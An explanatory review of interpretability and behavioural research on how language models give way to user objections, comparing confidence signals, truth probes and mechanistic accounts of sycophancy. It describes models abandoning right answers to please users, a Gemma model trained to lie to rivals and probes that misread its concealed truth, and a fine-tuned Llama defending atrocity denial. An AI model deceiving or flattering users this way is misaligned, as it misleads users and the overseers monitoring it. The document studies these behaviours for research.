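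When the user simply named a different answer, Qwen changed its own about as often whether the user was right or wrong. It corrected 70% of its wrong answers when given the right one and gave up 65% of its right answers when given a wrong one. Phi-4, a larger model from Microsoft, was more selective. After an objection that named an answer, it corrected 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers but lost only 8 of its roughly 140 right ones. A model that copied whatever the user named would not show this difference. Phi-4 seems to have used something learned in training to recognise correct answers that it hadn't produced unprompted.

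### Four signals in the same conversations

Tran also recorded four signals for each answer: verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a probe. Tran trained the probe on activations from the model's first answers to predict which of those answers were right, then kept it unchanged for the later turns. The table shows the average change in each signal from the first answer to the second.

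| Follow-up | Verbalized confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is correct | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

In every row, at least one signal rises while another falls. When the user named the correct answer, the model's accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but its verbalized confidence fell.

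The choice of signal also determines whether persuasion appears to improve the model's calibration, worsen it or leave it roughly unchanged. After an objection that named a wrong answer, the ECE of verbalized confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, that of likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and that of P(True) stayed close to 0.2. The apparent improvement in verbalized confidence is misleading, because its average stayed about 0.3 below accuracy at both turns. The AUROC of likelihood also worsened, from 0.85 to 0.63, while that of P(True) stayed at about 0.86, so P(True) could still separate right answers from wrong ones after the objection.

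Qwen's verbalized confidence averaged only 0.28 at the first turn, when it was right about 59% of the time. Such low confidence is unusual. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models of about this size reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Verbalized confidence seems to depend heavily on the model, the request or both. The drop in verbalized confidence after every follow-up was also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, and in Phi-4 confidence rose. When Tran reran the comparison on four other models, the signals still disagreed, but in different patterns.

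When Qwen abandoned a right answer after an objection that named a wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85. When it kept a wrong answer after the same kind of objection, P(True) fell by only 0.17, a difference that the averages don't show. Tran interprets P(True) as a sign of whether a contradiction has had an effect. But P(True) at the second turn measures confidence in the new answer, so a simpler explanation is that the model wrote the wrong answer and, when asked, gave it little chance of being true.

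### What the frozen probe follows

In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output rose even when the model repeated a wrong answer. After the request to answer again, it rose by 0.38 on the 81 wrong answers, all of which stayed wrong. The rise occurred for 79 of the 80 distinct questions (one question appeared twice). If the probe tracked truth, its output should rise only when the model moved to a right answer. Tran therefore describes the probe as following the answer the model keeps, not the truth, and calls its output a "persistence readout".

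Part of that rise occurred because Tran fitted the probe to these same first answers. The probe separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so it must have scored the wrong ones close to 0, which left their scores little room to fall. Tran later refitted the probe on some questions and tested it on others, which removes this problem. The rise in Qwen2.5-7B was then 0.32, still clearly above zero. In Llama 3 8B it was 0.20 after asking again and 0.12 after agreement. In Mistral 7B and Phi-4 the probe's output fell, in Qwen2-7B the change was too small to distinguish from zero, and in Qwen2.5-14B the direction depended on the follow-up. Before this check, the rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set.

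The name "persistence readout" also fits only some of the results. When Qwen switched from a wrong answer to the correct one that the user had named, the probe's output rose by 0.64, more than when Qwen kept a wrong answer. When Qwen gave up a right answer for a wrong one, the output fell by 0.35. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if the probe tracked truth. Truth can't explain the result for wrong answers that Qwen repeated, where the probe may be detecting repetition itself.

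Before running the experiment, Tran registered two hypotheses. The first was that, after misleading persuasion, the frozen probe would be better than verbalized confidence at predicting whether an answer was right. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with a margin of error that included zero. The second was that persuasion would raise verbalized confidence but not the probe's output, but verbalized confidence fell by 0.17. The comparison of the four signals was exploratory, so it needs repeating on new models before anyone relies on the details.

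### Errors that survive a fresh chat

Tran then tried to correct the 81 answers that were wrong at both turns. Repeated requests to answer again had fixed two of them by the fifth turn and three by the tenth. Asking the original question in a fresh chat fixed none. When Tran allowed the model to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly at both turns. Naming the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the 81, depending on the phrasing.

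The failure of the fresh chat is less informative than it looks, because Qwen always chose its most probable next word and so was almost bound to repeat its answer when asked the same question. Drawing several random samples would have shown whether Qwen strongly favored its wrong answers or only narrowly preferred them.

Tran registered the methods of two further studies in advance. They repeated the test on more questions and on models from three families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Tran claimed that only follow-ups containing an answer string repair such errors, and set a 15% repair rate without one as evidence against the claim. Under the registered scoring method, no follow-up without an answer string reached 15%. Under an alternative method, a follow-up that named nothing and invited Llama 3 8B to answer again had a repair rate of exactly 15%, though some of the answers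 counted as repaired had been right all along.

A correct answer also fixed errors when it came from a reference document instead of the user's opinion. Tran found that inserting a sentence from such a document corrected 67% to 76% of errors if the sentence contained the answer and 2% to 12% if it didn't. Sentences without the answer also turned 22% to 70% of right answers into wrong ones.

These persistent errors are good candidates for false beliefs because they remain when the question is asked again without pressure, which is the usual test. Qwen also corrects them easily when a user names the right answer, as a reasonable believer often should. But it changes its right answers almost as easily when a user suggests a wrong one.

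### Whether models defend the answers they are confident in

If a signal measures a model's credence, it should help predict which answers the model will defend. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if it doesn't defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. A model may meet this standard whether it defers rarely or often overall.

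Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured how closely seven models' confidence in their answers matched how often they kept those answers after a challenge. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence, then calculated the rank correlation between the groups' confidence and the share of answers the model kept in each group. GPT-4o did well on this consistency score, and Llama 3.1 8B did badly.

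Llama's score of −0.89 on obscure factual questions, measured with a version of P(True), suggested that it gave up its most confident answers first. When Pal and colleagues instead measured confidence by how often 100 random samples matched the first answer, Llama scored +0.64 on the same questions. The same change of measure raised Mistral Small's score on graduate-level science questions from −0.47 to +0.76. So whether a reversal by Llama suggests low or high confidence depends on the measure.

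The sampling measure has a built-in advantage in this test. An answer that a model gives in 60 of 100 samples is more likely to change by chance than one it gives in 99, even if the challenge has no effect. Some of the apparent consistency may therefore be sampling noise.

Pal and colleagues also had models bet on real forecasting questions and decide when to look up an answer. Across all the tests, how well calibrated a model was correlated only weakly with how consistently it acted on its confidence, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from seven models, but it gives no support to the idea that if a signal is well calibrated, the model must be acting on it.

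Other studies find a weak to moderate link between a model's confidence and its resistance to changing its answer. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models with lower stated confidence were more likely to follow a misleading text, but the correlations were only about 0.16 to 0.23 in six of eight models, and Claude's was close to zero. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) measured confidence from 0 to 5 during persuasion and found that it declined round by round before a model changed its answer. This decline is consistent with a weakening belief, although repeatedly asking for a number may have affected the outcome.

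*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found the clearest link between whether a model can work out an answer and whether it defends it. It tested newer models and sorted hard puzzles by whether a model could solve them reliably, instead of relying on reported confidence. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 1 of 80 conversations and 13 of 24. With maximum reasoning, it solved all the puzzles at the first attempt. Current models therefore defend what they can work out, and much of what looks like surrender happens when a model has no well-founded answer to give up. Puzzles may be a favourable case, since a model can check a solution step by step but can't check a remembered fact such as the capital of Australia.

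### One credence or several

Tran concludes from the disagreement between signals that two measures can't both estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different parts of a follow-up and move in opposite directions in the same conversation. If that is right, "how confident is the model now?" has no answer until someone chooses a measure.

A defender of a single credence can reply that the measures are biased instruments. Suppose a man with a steady temperature drinks hot tea and walks home through the snow. A thermometer in his mouth will show a rise and one on his forehead a fall, but he still has only one body temperature. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the standard statistical model for this kind of problem, in which each measurement depends on a hidden quantity plus an error. For a follow-up *f*, we can write the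 reading on measure *j* as

reading = *λⱼ* × credence + *bⱼ*(*f*) + noise,

where *λⱼ* is how strongly the measure responds to the credence and *bⱼ*(*f*) is the bias that the follow-up introduces. If the biases differ, two readings can move in opposite directions while the credence stays put.

Kim and Kang provide independent evidence of such biases. They changed the likelihood of fixed answers just by changing the text before them. An answer that already appears in the conversation is also easier to predict, so its likelihood should rise when the model repeats it, regardless of the model's credence in it.

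A defender who can choose any biases can explain any result, so the biases have to be estimated separately. Tran's data allow a rough estimate. Asking the model to answer again provides no new information and expresses no disagreement, so it should leave the credence roughly unchanged. Any change in a signal after that request is therefore an estimate of that signal's bias. Once we subtract those changes from the ones that followed an objection naming a wrong answer, all four signals fall: verbalized confidence by 0.07, likelihood by 0.12, the probe by 0.18 and P(True) by 0.27. Tran reports two of the signals separately for the 81 answers that stayed wrong under both follow-ups, and these also agree, with the probe falling by 0.11 and P(True) by 0.18.

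This calculation assumes that the biases add up and are the same for both follow-ups, and it uses averages from one small model. But it shows that the opposite signs in Tran's table are weak evidence against a single credence, because much of the disagreement comes from shifts in each signal that occur whenever the model answers a second time.

The two measurements also concern different claims. In transcript B, the first would give the model's confidence in Canberra and the second its confidence in Sydney. If the model switched its answer to please the user while its credences stayed at 0.95 in Canberra and 0.03 in Sydney, its measured confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.03. Changes in measured confidence are informative about belief only when the researcher measures confidence in the same claim both times.

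*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the single credence. Models answered a question and stated their confidence. In a later step, they saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For models that don't reason before answering, the probability they assigned to the chosen option predicted both about equally well.

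A single signal could produce that difference. If a model withholds every answer whose confidence is below some threshold, its confidence will predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if confidence is only a noisy estimate of being right. So Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could explain and tested the remainder, which should predict nothing if it were only noise. Across eight combinations of model and question set, the remainder predicted the decision to withhold an answer with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at 0.49, no better than chance. Stated confidence therefore seems to contain something besides a noisy estimate of correctness, which Kumaran describes as a readiness to commit.

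Activations from Gemma 4 fit this description. Right after the model answered, and before it was asked about withholding, one probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations.

A model's readiness to commit to an answer, and not only its option probability, could count as its credence. Kumaran treats the component that tracks correctness as the model's evidence for its answer. But people's credences also include mistaken confidence, which influences what they do and has no connection with being right. A model's readiness to stand by an answer could be this kind of confidence. If a degree of belief is what guides action, as Ramsey held, readiness would even be a better candidate for credence than the option probability. Kumaran accepts that a confidence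 signal needn't be well calibrated to count as confidence.

An intervention experiment gives some support to the idea that a single state guides action. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that shifting Gemma 3 27B's activations along a direction associated with confidence lowered the model's abstention rate from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. But the researchers had found this direction by comparing cases where the model favoured its best answer over abstaining with cases where it didn't, so an effect on abstention is largely to be expected.

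Pal and colleagues leave open whether the measures are poor readings of a real internal confidence or the model has no fixed confidence that it uses for every decision. The evidence so far rules out only the simplest version of the single-credence view, in which every measure is the same quantity plus random noise. A version in which the measures have known biases is still possible, but it has to predict how the measures will change, not just explain the changes afterwards.

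A researcher could test it with Transcript B by copying the conversation after the model has written "Sydney", then asking for P(True) and verbalized confidence for "The capital is Canberra" in some copies and for "The capital is Sydney" in others. As a control, the researcher could repeat this after a follow-up that merely asks the model to answer again. If the user's opinion changed a single credence, both measures should be lower for Canberra and higher for Sydney than in the control. If P(True) for Canberra stayed high while verbalized confidence in it fell sharply, the user's opinion would have changed the model's reported confidence much more than its judgment of the claim.

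## What probes read from the model's internal state during a conversation

If the model in transcript B wrote "Sydney" only to please the user, its activations might still represent Canberra as the capital. Truth probes are an attempt to detect this without relying on the model's answers or the probabilities of its words. They often work well on plain statements of fact, but their readings can reverse over a long conversation, and it isn't obvious what a reversed reading means.

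### How researchers build a truth probe

Researchers start with statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word, because only there has the model processed the whole statement. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

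score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until true statements mostly score above zero and false ones below. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose *h* contained only two numbers and training produced weights of 2 and −1, with *b* = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 0.5) would score 2.5, which converts to 0.92. One with activations (0.2, 1.4) would score −1, which converts to 0.27. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and true statements mostly lie further along it than false ones.

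Researchers keep probes simple because a more powerful classifier could learn to do the task itself, and its success would reveal little about the model. They also test each probe on statements that weren't in its training data. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, used statements about several topics, such as cities and animals. They trained probes on all but one topic and tested them on the remaining one.

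The layer a probe reads affects what it detects. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mostly pick up whether a sentence contains a negation. At layer 7, a direction that reverses for negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, while a direction that works for both kinds of sentence explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the direction that works for both was stronger.

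### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues proposed a method in 2022, contrast-consistent search (CCS), that doesn't need to know which statements are true. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two statements, training minimises the average of

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises the probe's outputs for a claim and its negation if they don't add up to 1, as probabilities should. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by giving every statement 0.5.

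The second term also stops CCS from measuring degrees of belief. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are penalized 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 are penalized 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme numbers even when the model is unsure. Swapping the two outputs leaves the penalty unchanged, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true.

Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80% with their method. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple sentences with LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, about the same as guessing. The probes met the consistency requirement almost perfectly, but they were picking up something other than truth.

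### The negation failures

Probes trained on labelled statements had a similar problem. Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed when Herrmann and Levinstein tested them on negated sentences. After training on several hundred negated sentences about companies, the probes still did badly on negated scientific facts, even though they had also been trained on the same facts without the "not".

Bürger and colleagues later found a likely reason that truth probes fail on negated sentences. A probe trained only on sentences without negations learns a mixture of two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Training on sentences with and without negations separates the two directions, so negation is no longer a good reason to reject truth probes.

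Other properties can still coincide with truth on the settled claims that researchers can label. Researchers can rule out such a property by adding statements on which it differs from truth, but they have to think of it first. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes what models encode as a simple notion of truth, namely consistency with most of the examples in the training data.

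### Readings that reverse during a conversation

These early tests used isolated statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how probe readings change as a conversation goes on, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had already replied. The probe took its reading at the answer word, so it could score both answers and not just the one the model would have chosen.

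They trained their first probe on questions with no conversation before them. They then added a short exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives false answers to two sample questions. On new questions after this exchange, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Gemma's accuracy on general questions also fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is the true one, so Gemma's beliefs presumably hadn't changed.

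To correct this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and labelled them by the real facts. A probe that detected the expected answer would now get those examples wrong. They used this improved probe for the conversations that followed and summarised its readings with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, *a*⁻ is the other answer, and the sum covers all the questions in a set. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the sum. If a conversation changes these scores to −1.5 and 0.5, the question adds −2 instead. A margin near zero means the probe no longer separates the answers overall, and a negative margin means it tends to score the other answer above the factual one.

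Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. The other was written by a language model, and in it an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both conversations, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were right.

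| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping as close as they could to the original user's messages. The readings changed in a similar way, so the reversal didn't depend on replaying someone else's words.

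They also replayed a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In another test, they extended the chakra conversation with a message telling the model it had been under evaluation, followed by a reply criticising its own earlier answers. This moved the readings on chakras much of the way back, although the margin remained negative.

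Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversation on the same subject.

The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context. The opposite-day reversal also occurred in Qwen3 14B, but Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test the longer conversations because Qwen answered the consciousness questions at about chance level to begin with. CCS was less reliable than the labelled probes, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

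The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because philosophers disagree about which answers to some of the consciousness questions are factual. But both conversations are dramatic role-plays, and neither has a user simply disputing a fact such as the capital of Australia. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations.

Other work supports the general finding that context affects truth readings. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth probes respond to the sentences before a claim, including some that shouldn't affect whether it is true. *Representations in Motion* (2026) lists the Lampinen study among several in which a model's representations reorganise as context accumulates. Tran describes an August 2026 experiment by Sarkar and colleagues in which one language model's assertion during a shared task could shift another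 model's internal reading of whether a claim was true. This is closer to a user saying "I think it's Sydney", although a partner in a shared task may well know something the model doesn't.

### Whether the model changed its belief

The simplest explanation of a reversed reading is that the model now believes something else. If so, the new reading should last until the model is given a reason to change its belief again, and the model should defend the new claim and draw conclusions from it.

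The scripted debate counts against this explanation, because few believers change their minds every time it is their turn to speak. But both sides gave arguments, so an extremely persuadable believer might show the same pattern. Lampinen and colleagues could test this by replacing the arguments with bare statements of each side's position. If the readings still alternated, persuasion couldn't be the reason.

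*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports a change that looks more like a change of belief. It examines emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the probe readings for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

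They also had the model assert a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The misaligned Llama defended 56% of such claims, and in a separate test it reasoned from them 82% of the time. The original model rarely did either. The probe readings for these claims also moved towards the average for true statements but stayed well short of it. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether Gemma would defend its claims about chakras or reason from them.

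### Whether the probe lost its meaning

The model's belief may also have stayed the same while the probe stopped measuring it. Even so, the probe was still detecting something systematic, because the margin for general facts held while the margin for the conversation's topic became negative. If the conversation had merely scrambled the activations, we would expect margins near zero on every subject.

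A probe may misread the model on topics it wasn't trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model might represent truth along the same axis for every subject but swap the true and false ends for some of them. A probe trained on other subjects would then label claims the model treats as true as false, and the reverse, even though the model's view of them hadn't changed.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a probe can produce a reversed reading. In the experiment, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either the true value or the answer that the task requires, because the two are always the same in those conversations. If it detects the required answer, its reading will be reversed with rivals, where the two are always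 opposite.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 (0.5 is chance) for the true value in conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of cases in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe.

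The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the truth from the required answer. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe could read a stated value by layer 4 but could read an inferred one reliably only from about layer 24, which suggests that the probe for the inferred value wasn't just finding a copied word.

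Training a new probe for each condition can create reversals too. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings, and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each wording. On the rival conversations, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on another wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe and the single probe both scored perfectly with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986. A probe can therefore pass the usual held-out test and still give reversed readings in another context.

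A fixed probe isn't always the better choice, because the right direction may change. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four small models to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activations before a false reply from those before a true one, and measured the angle between the differences with and without the passage. These differences were almost at right angles in early layers. They were closest in the middle layers but never coincided, and the angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. For any single statement, however, the subtraction also captures the difference between being told to support it and being told to refute it, so some of the angle may be unrelated to truth.

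Like Jayabahu's conversations with rivals, the opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data separate the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. But they don't separate the truth from what the model's character believes, because an assistant playing opposite day still believes the Earth is smaller than the sun and just says the reverse. A probe that detected the character's beliefs would have fitted all of the training data.

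### Whether the reading follows the role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the third explanation, that the activations represent what the model's current character would consider true. If so, the readings should switch when the speaker does, as they did in the scripted argument. Replayed and genuine conversations should also have similar effects, since both establish a role. A story should have less effect because the model is writing it rather than playing a character in it.

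*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests why a model might track something like this. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, and so do false ones, so a model can predict the next sentence better if it tracks which kind of text it is reading. In a very small model, this pattern was enough to produce a direction that separates true statements from false ones. On this account, the direction exists because it helps predict what a source will write next, which may depend more on the source's views than on the facts. It doesn't explain why Gemma's readings reversed for chakras but not for general science.

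Sturgeon and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the role explanation. They had Llama play 15 historical characters and compared false claims the character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Given only a system prompt describing the character, Llama answered every question about its identity in character. If truth readings followed the role, the readings for claims Darwin would have accepted should have moved close to those for true statements.

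Prompts and examples of the character's answers changed the truth probe's readings very little. Even training Llama on 300 such answers raised the readings for claims the character would accept by only 0.05 on the scale from false to true. These readings were still higher than those for claims the character would reject, so the role had some effect. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to detect which false claims a character would accept. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the model can represent a character's opinions separately from the facts.

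A more intensive method trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. This raised the probe readings by 0.12. After this training, Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after training on the 300 answers.

The difference from Gemma could have several causes. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in a user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues placed it in the model's own reply, but Sturgeon and colleagues got nearly the same results when they also tried placing it in the reply. The models were also different. Perhaps the most important difference is that Gemma's conversations already contained many statements by the assistant on the topic, while the prompts for Darwin mostly established who he was. If so, a reversed reading depends less on having a role than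 on having already made similar claims in that role. Tran's finding that a probe's output can rise when a model simply repeats an answer is consistent with this, although it held in only two of the six models tested on new questions.

An experiment could check this by having the model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns and taking a probe reading after each one. A large shift would suggest that the accumulated claims affect the readings, while a small one would suggest that the model treats Darwin as an obvious pretence, like a character in a story.

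### Whether a probe can settle which answer was real

Suppose a probe classifies "The capital is Canberra" as true in transcript B before the user objects, and as false after the model has written "Sydney". Each reading then matches the answer the model gave at the time, just as the readings about chakras became negative while Gemma's answers became wrong. The readings alone don't settle which answer is the model's belief, because someone who favors the first answer can say that the probe now tracks a deferential role, while someone who favors the later one can say that the belief changed.

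Running more tests after the probe's reading has reversed could help tell the explanations apart. The table shows the results each explanation predicts.

| Test | The belief changed | The probe lost its meaning | The reading follows the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a geographer whose lines the model writes, and read the claim about Canberra again | Still false | No clear prediction | True |
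| Train a new probe on known facts from many conversations in which the model gave way | False | True | True, if the model stores facts apart from the role's views |
| Ask which city a visitor to parliament should fly to | Sydney | Canberra, unless the model is still deferring | Sydney, while the role lasts |

A reading that stays the same is easier to interpret. If the probe still marks Canberra as the capital while the model writes "Sydney", the probe isn't just following the model's latest answer or its role. This is some evidence that the model changed what it said but not what it believed. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) found a similar gap for facts stated in a prompt, such as which of two people is a nurse. The facts they decoded from the activations could still match the prompt even when the model's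 replies didn't.

Truth readings also weakly predict how a model will respond to a challenge. For the historical characters trained on example answers, Sturgeon and colleagues compared each claim's reading with whether the model defended the claim after "Are you sure?" The model defended about 7% of claims whose readings were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, so the readings help somewhat when comparing many claims but don't support a conclusion about a single transcript.

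But a probe can also give a steady reading because it measures how often people make a claim. Most texts that mention Australia's capital identify it as Canberra, and a user's objection doesn't change how common that claim is. Such a probe would mark Canberra as true even if the model's belief had really changed.

A model may also contain a fact without using it. Jayabahu pushed the lying Gemma model's activations along the direction the successful probe had found, but at most 2 in 1,000 tested answers became truthful. A stronger push had much more effect on a Qwen model, but it could have worked by favouring one answer regardless of the facts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that pushing another Gemma model's activations towards truth did little to stop it from changing its answers under pressure.

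For transcript C, even a steady probe reading would be hard to interpret. Nobody can label opinions about compulsory voting as true or false, so the researcher would have to train the probe on facts and assume the model represents its opinions the same way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for ethical questions, but it also reversed in the opposite-day conversation.

For factual questions, researchers can check whether a probe's readings respond to good reasons. In transcript D, the user's argument should change the reading for "There are 41 numbers" from false to true. The readings should not change if a user only says "I think it's 42". If a probe passed both tests on many problems like this one, and still marked Canberra as the capital after the model had written "Sydney", researchers could reasonably conclude that the user had changed the model's answer but not its belief.

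## Whether the first answer survives inside a model that gives way

If a probe still marks Canberra as the capital after the model in transcript B has written "Sydney", that doesn't show how the information affected the answer. The model may have worked out "Canberra" again and then replaced it, or the user's remark may have changed how the model worked out its answer, so that "Canberra" was never the leading candidate the second time.

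### Two accounts of giving way

On the override account, the model still computes its first answer after the follow-up, but a later step replaces it. On the recomputation account, the follow-up changes the computation before the model reaches any answer, so the result is different. The table shows what each account predicts.

| | Override | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle layers | The first answer takes the lead, as it would without the follow-up | The follow-up affects the activations before any answer leads |
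| Late layers | The new answer overtakes the first | The new answer is the first to take a clear lead |
| Interventions | Disabling a late component that favours the user brings the first answer back | Blocking the follow-up's influence before the model retrieves an answer brings the first answer back |
| Written reasoning | Supports the first answer until the conclusion departs from it | Moves towards the new answer and supports it |

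Recomputation isn't a fault in itself. In transcript D, the user's argument should change how the model counts.

Researchers test these predictions with three main methods. With the logit lens, they compute word probabilities from an earlier layer instead of the last one, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In activation patching, they run the model with and without the user's opinion and copy the activations at one place from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the activations at that place helped produce it. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and see whether the answer changes.

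Researchers can also switch off single components, usually attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current one. These methods require access to a model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models, most of which are several generations old and have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Where a stated opinion enters

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models multiple-choice exam questions, each preceded by a user's stated belief in a randomly chosen wrong option. The models picked that option 63.7% of the time on average. This figure overstates how often they gave way, because it includes questions they couldn't have answered correctly anyway.

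For two of the models, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and scored each option *x* as

score(*x*) = (*lₓ* − *l*ₘᵢₙ) / (*l*ₘₐₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ),

where *lₓ* is the option's logit, the number from which the model computes its probability. The leading option scores 1 and the last one 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the user had given no opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if the user had. With an opinion present, the right answer never built up a strong lead for later layers to overturn. Despite the paper's title, this fits recomputation better than override.

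Wang and colleagues also patched activations between the two kinds of run at layer 32, the last layer of Llama. Patching in one direction reduced the model's agreement with the user, and patching in the other produced agreement. Both accounts predict this result, because the answer is almost decided by that layer.

The logit lens detects only answers that are nearly ready to be written, so it could miss an earlier effect of the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for such an effect in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used science questions that a model answered correctly alone but got wrong when a user named a wrong option, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". In a control without any opinion, they swapped two options' letters so that the right answer became B. The model then also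 wrote B, but because B was now correct.

They patched one layer at a time from the plain run into each of the other two and measured

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed),

where Δ is the original answer's logit minus the new answer's. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 with the opinion, and patching a layer raises it to 1. The recovery is then 3/6, or 0.5.

In Llama, patching the run with swapped letters had almost no effect before layer 17. Recovery jumped at that layer, where the model retrieves its answer. In the run with the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The opinion was therefore in place several layers before the model retrieved any answer, as the recomputation account predicts.

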